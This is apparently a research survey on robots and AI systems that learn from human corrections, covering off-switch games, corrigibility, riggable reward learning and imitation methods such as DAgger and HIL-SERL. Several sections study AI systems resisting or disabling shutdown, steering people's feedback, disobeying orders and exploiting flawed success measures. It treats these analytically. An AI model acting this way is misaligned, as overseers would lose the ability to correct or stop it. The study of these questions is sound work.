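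*Pessimistic Median of MLEs* estimates each labeller's weights by maximum likelihood and puts a range of plausible values around each estimate. It then finds the possible medians for each feature within these ranges, and chooses the policy whose worst-case performance across those medians is best. Suppose three labellers give some feature the weights 1, 2 and −5. The average is negative, but the median is 1, so the system provides as much of the feature as it can. The labeller with −5 can't change this by pretending their weight is −100.

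If the system could read the reported weights directly, the method would be exactly strategyproof. Because it has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, a labeller may still gain a little by misreporting. With high probability, the gain is at most proportional to

κ √(d/n)

apart from a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features and κ measures how well the labeller's comparisons cover the possible policies. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The comparisons have to cover every policy that a false report might bring about, whereas the usual guarantees for RLHF require coverage only of the best one.

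The method's average reward also approaches the best possible as the number of labellers grows, as long as the number of comparisons per labeller grows fast enough. This requires the median weight to be close to the average in a large group, as it is when people's weights are spread symmetrically. If 60 per cent of people had a weight of 1 and 40 per cent had −4, the median would be 1 and the average −1, however many people took part. The system would then provide a feature that does more harm than good.

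The assumption that features are independent is also a strong one for robots. A robot may have to take a longer path to stay away from a laptop, so it cannot set path length and distance from the laptop separately. The sizes of the weights then matter as well as their signs, and a person may gain by overstating one weight so that the robot favors that feature over another.

### From labels to corrections

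These results concern preference labels and don't transfer directly to corrections, because each labeller answers a fixed number of questions chosen by someone else, while a person correcting a robot decides when to step in, how hard to push and how often. Under the all-at-once update, every push adds another term to the weights. If one person lowers the height feature by 0.3 once and another raises it by 0.3 five times before the robot replans, the robot learns to carry cups higher. The second person gains influence by pushing more often, without having to exaggerate any single push. Estimating each person's weights separately and then taking the median would remove this advantage, but this requires identifying who made each push.

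On the other hand, a false correction usually burdens the person more than a false label does. Someone who pushes a cup too high has to make the effort and then live with the height for the rest of that run. Research on self-interested corrections seems to be scarce, but two papers examine a similar drawback of lying for people who demonstrate a task or operate a robot remotely. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), several people try to influence one robot. Experiments confirmed that demonstrations may misrepresent people's preferences when the robot uses maximum-entropy IRL. When people operated the robot themselves and received a reward for each action, lying was less attractive because it immediately reduced their reward.

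The size of this effect depends on how much of the reward is still to come. Suppose the person who wants 60 cm corrects one run and the robot then averages their height with an honest 20 cm for N later runs. If we leave out the effort of pushing, they choose the height h that minimises

(h − 60)² + N((h + 20)/2 − 60)²

People push to 68 cm, a mild exaggeration, when their correction affects one later run, and to about 89 cm when it affects ten. They have a much stronger reason to exaggerate a correction that the robot will use for years than one that affects only the next run.

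In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) study a setting where people first work for themselves while a robot watches, and then the robot works for all of them. They prove that if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work, that work reveals their true preferences. The robot's rule for choosing what to do is then strategyproof, even though no one person dictates the outcome and the robot can choose among more than two outcomes. But people buy robots to do most of the work, and the more work a robot does, the harder it is for people to earn a large enough share themselves.

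### A learner that influences its own feedback

The robot can also behave strategically. If it chooses its actions based on the reward it expects to have learned by the end, it may gain by steering people towards feedback that makes its task easier. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this steering.

A learning process gives each reward function R a probability after any complete history h of actions and observations. It is *unriggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn is the same whatever policy it follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if what the agent learns about the reward comes entirely from learning about the world:

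P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can then help it find out which environment it is in, but they cannot change which reward is right in that environment. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

The researchers give the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what one parent advises. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child can choose which parent to ask and accepts the first answer as final.

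| What the child believes | If the child asks the mother | If the child asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Even odds | Even odds | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

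When the parents' answers are independent, the child can't expect to gain by choosing one parent over the other. But if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, so no fact about the world determines which reward is right. Such a process can still lead to bad behaviour. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing is easier.

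A riggable process can lead an agent to accept a worse result under every reward it might learn. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a banker's reward of 9 is higher than a doctor's reward of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid where both parents would recommend medicine. The agent learned to avoid both parents and go directly to the banker's money. Without an answer from either parent, it gave the two careers equal weight and expected a reward of 4.9, but its reward by the parents' standard was −0.1.

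A shared robot could rig its learning in a similar way. If carrying cups at 60 cm is easier than at 20 cm, and the robot adopts the ideal of whoever corrects it, it gains by working when only the person who wants 60 cm is in the room. This danger arises when a robot takes its own future learning into account as it plans, which most of the robots described earlier don't do. Losey and colleagues' robot, for example, doesn't consider how its motion will affect later pushes.

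Cooperative IRL lets a robot plan ahead in this way, but treats the person's θ as a fixed fact for the robot to discover. If the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, its learning is uninfluenceable according to its own model. This protection can fail if people's corrections depend on their mood or on who is present in ways the model leaves out. The robot may then bring about the corrections it prefers and treat them as evidence.

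As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the agent's goal by what would have happened under different circumstances. An agent that has to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now could write the reward itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is the reward the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. In the grid, the researchers defined the right career as the one the agent would have heard about if it had gone straight to the mother, so the agent had no reason to avoid her.

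The remedy is hard to apply to corrections. A robot could aim for the reward that people's pushes would have revealed if it had followed a fixed default plan, but people push in response to what the robot actually does, including mistakes it would not have made under that plan. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, designers must settle in advance much of what counts as valid feedback.

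## Should a system that learns from interventions let itself be switched off?

A robot can learn from being stopped only if the person is still able to stop it. A robot that plans ahead may have a reason to prevent the person from doing so, since it can't finish its task once it is off. Suppose a robot is trained only to minimise interventions, with a penalty of 1 for each stop, and a person would stop 30 per cent of its runs. The robot scores −0.3 per run on average if it leaves the stop button alone and 0 if it blocks the button. It gains by blocking the button because it treats a stop only as a penalty, not as evidence of what the person wants.

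*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have an incentive to keep its off switch working. The game is a small case of cooperative IRL, in which the robot pursues a reward that only the person knows. The robot is considering one action. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

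Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 7 − 4.5 = 2.5 on average. A person who makes no mistakes allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision is worth 7 on average. The switch adds 4.5, which is the average loss that the person prevents.

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

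where U is the action's value and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. If the person never errs, Δ is the smaller of two amounts, the average loss they prevent (4.5 here) and the average gain they permit (7). Neither can be negative, so the robot never gains by disabling the switch, and it strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

This works because the person's decision depends on the action's value. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 2.5, and the robot would do better to act.

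### How much human error deference can survive

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 7(1 − ε) − 4.5ε = 7 − 11.5ε. This is better than acting only when ε is below about 0.39, and that limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a faultless person | Error rate above which acting is better |
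|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 8.75 | 9.5 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about the action's value should wait for a person's decision only if that person is perfectly rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch, because the toddler lacks the car's information about what to do.

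The table also shows how learning from a person can weaken a robot's reason to defer to them. Suppose the person errs 10 per cent of the time and the robot begins 70 per cent sure that the action is good. The robot waits, and the person allows the action. Permission is nine times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, so the robot becomes 95 per cent sure. If the same choice comes up again, acting is worth about 8.9 and waiting about 8.5, so the robot no longer asks. Usually this helps the person, who would have stopped a good action one time in ten. But in about one case in 22, the person allowed a bad action by mistake, and the robot keeps doing harm without giving them another chance to stop it. A robot that expects many more runs might ask a few extra times, but it still has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident.

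The two kinds of human error affect deference differently. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers, whatever it believes and however the person errs. These are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. If the person stops good actions with probability ε₁ and allows bad ones with probability ε₂, waiting in the example is worth

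7(1 − ε₁) − 4.5ε₂

and the robot should wait if 7ε₁ is less than 4.5(1 − ε₂). A lax person who never stops a good action keeps the robot's deference however many bad ones they miss short of all, since they can only improve on what it would have done alone. An overcautious person who catches every bad action loses it if they also stop more than 64 per cent of the good ones. When the robot already favours acting, its reason for bypassing someone comes from their false alarms.

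Wängberg and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes as a rational person who sometimes wants the exact opposite of what they really want. The perverse planner, which no amount of behaviour can rule out, relies on the same device. In this model, whenever the person makes a mistake, the robot and the person are opponents in a zero-sum game, even though the robot is trying to serve them.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing which action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. The game also assigns no penalty to asking. At 95 per cent confidence, even a faultless person's decision adds only 0.75, so the robot would not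 ask if the penalty were larger than that.

Many of the learners described earlier have too little uncertainty about what a person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates a person's preferences from their signals. When the person is only partly rational, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and the paper warns against learning models that leave uncertainty out. A robot that turns pushes into a single best set of weights leaves out that uncertainty. It makes no plans about its switch, but a more capable planner using the same estimate would have a reason to overrule anyone who sometimes errs.

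### When the person and the robot see different things

So far the person has known what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each side only part of the information. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has obtained code to do it. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

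| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses because the average payoff is −1, and a person with version 2.0 agrees because it is +2. This earns an average of 1 over the four cases. The pair do better, earning an average of 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant then bypasses a perfectly rational person who shares its goal, because that person can't tell the two kinds of code apart and would refuse legacy code on the computer where it works best.

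If the person were told which code it is, the assistant could ask every time, and the person could allow the two good combinations and refuse the others, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that either side can safely make all the decisions if it knows everything relevant that the other knows.

Smaller improvements, however, can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant's best policy is always to ask if the person sees only the first digit. If the person sees the full number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person makes fewer of the decisions. In another constructed case, adding one message to those the assistant can send changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

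Although these policies by definition earn the pair the highest possible payoff, Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff may leave out things the person cares about, in which case losing the chance to intervene could be harmful. They leave open how often such situations arise outside examples built to show the effect. They model a single round with a rational person and free feedback.

### When should a robot disobey an order?

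In the off-switch game, the person can only allow or forbid one action. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person orders a particular action at every step, and the robot may carry it out or ignore it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the person picks orders according to the Boltzmann model. One robot always follows the latest order. Another infers the weights from all the orders so far, then takes the best action under its estimate.

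The best possible robot is of the second type. It picks the action favoured by the average of its belief about the weights. On average it does at least as well as the obedient robot, and it follows every order only if the person never errs. If someone usually asks for the cup at 20 cm and once asks for 90 cm, the robot can treat the 90 cm request as a mistake.

The less reliable the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly from that person. In simulations with ten features and ten possible actions, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. Milli and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which a designer who insists on obedience gives up whatever the robot could have gained by correcting the person's mistakes.

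All this assumes that the robot has the right features. Suppose a robot that represents only height can carry a cup over a laptop at 20 cm, over it at 80 cm, or around it at 50 cm. The person orders the robot to go around to protect the laptop. A positive weight on height makes 80 cm best and a negative weight makes 20 cm best, so no weight singles out the route the person ordered. The robot can't represent the person's reason for the order, so it overrules them.

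In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and sometimes earned less than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few. But according to the work on unexplained pushes, a robot with more features is also more likely to find a wrong explanation that fits a correction.

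A wrong β can change how the belief-averaging robot behaves, but it doesn't affect a robot that uses the most likely weights with no prior. That second robot also follows the first order it receives whenever some set of weights would make the order the best choice, provided the designer allows large enough weights. Milli and colleagues use this property to check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it works out whether the weights inferred from that order alone would have led it to obey. If they often would not, some feature is probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing and equally well when they were not.

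Even with the right features, a correct human action may fail to redirect a robot. For example, the earlier robot that watches where someone walks to find out whether grass is allowed might start 80 per cent sure that it is. A person who never errs then takes the pavement. That person would take the pavement half the time even if grass were allowed, so the robot is still 67 per cent sure and may walk across the grass. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this limit as an inference ceiling. It appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another, and greater human reliability does not remove it. The paper links it to incorrigibility, a system's failure to accept correction, and studies people who choose informative actions and robots that expect them to.

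### An error the robot cannot doubt

A robot may be unsure of the weights in a person's reward formula but assume that the formula itself is correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in the formula can remove the robot's reason to obey.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, but the robot considers both equally likely. In one robot out of ten, a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person tells it about θ. In 5 per cent of all games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Averaged over all games, that is a loss of 2.5 per game. No game can earn more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall whatever orders they give.

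Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot uses the same faulty formula to decide whether to obey it. Hard-coding the robot's response to the switch helps, because the person can then order the safe action and press the switch if the robot disobeys. This strategy earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will take that route.

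Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting a shutdown. If the reward is large, robots that work properly also shut down and produce no value for the person. Another proposal, *utility indifference*, gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In the simple version that Carey tests, even a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

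The check for missing features can also fail. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions as one. The person always orders the better action. The robot records that it predicted the order correctly, but always carries out the worse action. The check finds nothing wrong, even if the better action was to shut down.

These examples show that the off-switch result can fail, but they don't show how often real robots would have such faults. Still, an off switch is meant for cases where something else has gone wrong, so Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that can override the robot's actions. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module, and no incentive to bypass it, across a wide range of errors elsewhere in its software. Carey considers this feasible but doesn't provide a design.

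### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game gives the robot only one source of information, the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the running example, suppose the robot could learn the action's true value by watching people, at a loss of c. Disabling the switch, watching and then deciding is worth 7 − c. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting for their decision is worth 5.85, so the robot prefers to disable the switch and watch whenever c is below 1.15.

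The person might have little to complain about if the robot learned the true value, but Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that it may learn something else. His objection, known as *fully updated deference*, is that uncertainty protects people only until the robot has gathered all the evidence it considers worth having. After that, it has no reason to defer, and if its way of learning was flawed, it pursues the wrong goal. A robot that foresees this also has a reason to resist being switched off now, because it expects to achieve more later.

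*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. When people try to switch it off, it finds out their favourite colour and carries on. The robot with no feature for laptops is in a similar position on a smaller scale. The essay includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game.

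Russell replies that such an AI is certain of something false, which should never happen to one that starts with a broad enough prior. He adds that if its prior excludes the true goal but includes one that differs by 0.1 per cent, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also questions the plan of resisting and watching. Watching is itself an action that the AI can announce, and the AI should let people decide whether to allow it unless it is sure that they would. It could be sure only if watching were guaranteed to be harmless.

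Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the goals it hasn't ruled out. He believes this average would be disastrously far from what people want under any learning rule they know how to write down. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but it wouldn't produce one that lets people correct a mistake in the rule.

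According to the essay, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that no evidence would correct. If its hypotheses include the true reward and it interprets evidence correctly, it would resist a shutdown only when it expected resisting to serve people better. The objection therefore depends on misspecification. Broadening the hypotheses only partly solves this, because a robot that considers every possible goal together with every possible pattern of human error can't tell the combinations apart by watching. Its remaining uncertainty doesn't make it defer either, because deference requires the person's decision to be informative. In the running example, if the person is right only half the time, waiting is worth 1.25 and acting is worth 2.5.

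Russell's 0.1 per cent is also an error in the goal itself, and Skalse and Abate's results show that a nearly correct model of the person doesn't guarantee a nearly correct goal. But those results don't establish Yudkowsky's stronger claim that every rule anyone could write today would end in disaster.

### Obedience that does not come from inference

*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates three conditions for deference through uncertainty: the AI must have well-calibrated doubts about its objective, people's interventions must be good evidence about that objective, and the AI must have no better way to get the same information. The paper also discusses a suggestion from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that does not depend on these conditions, which is to reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown. It calls it plausible that such training would make acceptance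 of correction a stable trait.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) formally models learned deference. An AI chooses at each step whether to act or ask, and the off-switch game is the special case in which the person always checks when asked. With suitable rewards, the AI learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when that is safe, even if it has no doubt about what the person wants. Its deference therefore depends on rewards that distinguish risky situations from safe ones.

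A penalty for bypassing the person also has to be large enough relative to the stakes. Suppose a robot is 95 per cent sure of its action and loses 5 points if it doesn't wait for the person. The penalty raises the error rate it tolerates from the person from 7 per cent to 56 per cent. But if the stakes are ten times higher, at +100 and −150, the same penalty raises that tolerance only to 12 per cent. Non-Archimedean utilities, named in the title of *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), are one way round this. They allow one consideration to outrank any amount of another, so a robot could rank obeying a shutdown instruction above any amount of task reward. The paper also requires that the robot never cause a shutdown that the person doesn't want, and that its preferences about the task be independent of its preferences about the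 switch.

Unconditional obedience also has drawbacks. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, and that designers err on the side of obedience until then.

The running example shows how good a robot's judgement would have to be before obedience stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the robot is 95 per cent sure that its action is good and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, it loses about 0.28 per decision by waiting for the person. If the action is good only 70 per cent of the time, it gains 3.35 by waiting. A rule that makes the robot wait is therefore better on average if the robot is overconfident by this much in more than about one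 case in 13.

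## Why infer a reward at all when corrections can be imitated?

A robot can learn to let people switch it off, and can learn from their corrections, without inferring what they want. If someone lowers the cup whenever the robot lifts it too high, the robot can learn to lower the cup at that point. This is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy directly on a person's actions. The simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict what the person did in each recorded situation. It needs no planner or list of features, which makes it attractive for tasks like folding laundry, where nobody has worked out what the features should be.

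### Why copied behaviour drifts

A cloned policy learns from situations the person reached, but its own actions can lead it into different ones. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step of a 100-step task, and a mistake takes it somewhere the person never went, so every remaining step goes wrong too. About one run in ten then contains a mistake, and on average half the steps in that run are bad. Averaged over all runs, that is about 5 bad steps per run. In a task twice as long, the average is about 19.

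Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express this as a bound. Let J be the total cost of a run of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If a policy π departs from the expert's policy π* with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first copies some demonstrations. It then acts by itself while the system records the states it reaches, and the expert says what they would have done in each one. The learner adds these answers to all its earlier data, trains again and repeats the process. If the resulting policy departs from the expert with probability ε in its own states, then

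J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. In the 100-step task, T²ε is 10. If the expert can always recover from a mistake at a cost of 5, uTε is only 0.5. But some mistakes are impossible to undo, and u can then be as large as T, which removes the advantage. The learner also needs a policy that can match the expert in all these new states, and the number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT.

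Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a policy cloned from a human driver did not improve with more data, because the driver's laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. Cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had never been in that position. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those states and the policies learned to get out.

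### Letting the person take over

DAgger is awkward for human experts. A driver has to show how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them, or responds only some of the time because control switches at random between driver and learner. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that drivers experience this as lag in the controls and may overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the driver takes over when the car seems unsafe and keeps sole control until they hand it back. The learner copies only what the driver does during these recoveries.

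The researchers compared HG-DAgger, DAgger and further cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. All three started from the same kind of policy, cloned from 10,000 of the driver's actions. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. These tests covered only five arrangements of obstacles, and the researchers treat the results as a reason for further trials. They also warn against using the method where people can't spot danger and react quickly.

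Both of DAgger's bounds include J(π*), the expert's own cost, so a learner that copies a poor expert perfectly will perform poorly. HG-DAgger assumes that people give good corrections if nothing interrupts them. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrective actions were less efficient than their demonstrations, which casts doubt on this assumption.

Partial corrections cause a further problem because the learner keeps its old data. Consider the person who always moves the cup halfway to 20 cm, and a robot that carries it at the average of all the heights where they have let go. The first push takes the cup from 80 to 50 cm, so the robot carries it at 50 cm. The person then moves it to 35 cm, and the robot averages the two heights and tries 42.5 cm. After ten corrections, it still carries the cup at about 31 cm, because the first and least accurate correction counts as much as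 the last. With coactive learning, which assumes only that each push is an improvement, the robot came within 2 mm of the right height after seven corrections. A robot that copied only the latest height would also get there quickly, but it would copy every slip of the hand.

### Giving the robot a separate measure of success

A robot that can tell whether it has finished the task doesn't have to trust corrections completely. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) built HIL-SERL on this principle in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. For each task, they train a classifier to recognise success from camera images, typically using about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The robot receives a reward when the classifier detects success and no reward otherwise. In most tasks, it starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, then practises while a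 person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary.

The system keeps demonstrations and corrections in one store and everything that happens during practice in another. It draws half of each training batch from each store, which gives corrections a disproportionately large influence on training. But it doesn't treat them as optimal, because it uses reinforcement learning to evaluate them by whether success follows. The researchers advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the robot then overestimates the value of its situation and training can become unstable.

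HIL-SERL's 12 test tasks included inserting computer memory, using two robot arms to fit a car dashboard, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. It succeeded in all 100 trials of every task, while imitation succeeded in 49.7 per cent on average. Imitation did best at clipping a cable into place, with 95 per cent success, and worst at fitting a timing belt, with 2 per cent. HIL-SERL was also faster, completing tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 for imitation. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though the timing belt took six.

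For ten of the tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of interventions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a task reward lets a robot learn more from about the same amount of human help. Interventions were impractical for the other two tasks, whipping the Jenga block and flipping an object in a pan, so the researchers compared HIL-SERL with cloning from 50 and 200 demonstrations.

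In another test, the robot received 200 demonstrations instead of corrections. Its success rate fell to 48 per cent for inserting memory and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100 per cent for flipping the object. Corrections therefore seem to matter most when the robot is unlikely to find a solution by itself.

Other groups have had lower success rates with HIL-SERL. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran it on five tasks and measured an average success rate of 81 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for a large pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on 20 demonstrations per task. People controlled the robot for 34.3 per cent of the HIL-SERL training steps. The group then added a model that detects stalled progress and steers the robot towards a promising situation from an earlier intervention, which raised success to 88 per cent and cut human control to 14.6 per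 cent. They measured each success rate with only 20 trials per task, but the results suggest that a robot can also learn when to correct itself.

### Labelling every takeover as good

The company Physical Intelligence has applied a mixed approach to a much larger model. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) starts with a vision-language-action model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. A robot then practises a particular task, sometimes with an expert who can take over, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.

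A second network learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. Suppose it predicts 100 before the robot acts and 85 after the robot has taken 10 steps. The robot made 15 steps of progress in 10 steps, so its actions have an *advantage* of +5. During training, actions with an advantage above the task's threshold get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". The model learns to produce both kinds of action, given the label. When the robot works alone, the model always receives the positive label.

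Actions during a takeover are labeled positive regardless of their advantage. If the person used ten steps and the prediction fell only from 100 to 98, the advantage would be −8, but the model would still learn to treat these actions as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also write in the same paper that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore rely on takeovers to fix large mistakes and on the robot's own practice to refine the details.

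The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. The main baseline was the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task but before practice. Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90 per cent for every task except varied laundry.

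The paper's main experiments don't separate the effect of corrections from the effect of practice. For boxes, each round of training used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. But after two rounds without corrections, the robot's successes per hour at folding T-shirts and shorts rose by 50 per cent. In a stricter test, where a shirt's collar had to face up, it reached 97 per cent success, again without corrections. The results therefore support the combined method but give little evidence of how much the corrections contributed or how much harm a bad one would do.

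### Penalising the steps before a takeover

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses an intervention both as an action to copy and as a sign that something had just gone wrong. The robot starts with a policy that imitates 20 demonstrations, and this policy is then left unchanged. A second network learns a *residual*, an adjustment to add to each of the first policy's actions. When a person takes over, this network's target is the person's action minus the one the first policy would have chosen.

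The robot gets a reward of 10 for success and −2 for failure. It also loses 0.05 for the last step before a takeover, 0.03 for the second-to-last and 0.018 for the third-to-last. Only the first two takeovers in a run count, so these penalties never total more than 0.2 and can't outweigh the reward for success. By contrast, RLIF's only reward is the penalty for an intervention.

At seven steps per second, the three steps cover less than half a second. If the person needed a second to react, the penalty would miss the action that alarmed them, although reinforcement learning can carry some of the penalty back to earlier steps.

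The researchers tested the method on inserting a peg, fitting a lid into a vent, and routing a cable around an obstacle before plugging it in. They trained for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on each of the others. The table shows final success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs for the methods that trained online.

| Method | Peg, easy | Peg, hard | Vent lid | Cable, two cameras | Cable, three cameras |
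|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 20 demonstrations | 36 | 28 | 44 | 46 | 70 |
| Imitation, 100 demonstrations | 84 | 60 | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| Residual learning without interventions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIL-SERL | 100 | 94 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Res-HIL | 100 | 96 | 100 | 88 | 100 |

HIL-SERL had to learn the whole cable task from scratch within 45 minutes, so its scores of zero don't show that it would fail with more time. Res-HIL's advantage over imitation is more informative, because Res-HIL did better with 20 demonstrations and some corrections than imitation did with 100 demonstrations.

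The researchers also tested Res-HIL on the easy peg task with parts of the method removed. Without the penalties, success was 92 per cent after 30 minutes, and the robot still needed regular help. When the robot didn't copy the person's actions, success was only 20 per cent. Res-HIL therefore depends heavily on corrections being good enough to copy, but they don't have to be optimal, because the task reward can steer the robot away from bad ones.

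The vent lid task shows a limit of rewarding a robot for finishing. The robot was supposed to insert one edge of the lid and then the other, but HIL-SERL's policy sometimes pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. The policy would have scored 100 per cent if those attempts had counted as successes. If a measure of success leaves out something people care about, the robot may learn a shortcut that they would have stopped.

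### When a user edits a draft

Someone who edits a language model's draft gives it a correction in text. Suppose a user asks for an email to a colleague, and the model writes four paragraphs, starting with "I hope you're well." The user deletes the greeting, shortens the first two paragraphs and sends the result.

Developers can train the model to copy the user's edited email. This treats the user as a near-optimal corrector, as HG-DAgger does. If the user didn't bother to fix a clumsy last paragraph, the model learns to write clumsy last paragraphs.

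They can also treat the two versions as a preference pair, in which the user prefers the edited email to the draft. This is the assumption behind coactive learning. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of each paragraph, the unchanged paragraph adds the same amount to both versions and cancels out, so the pair gives no information about it. But a pair doesn't show which change mattered, since the user may dislike the greeting, long emails or both.

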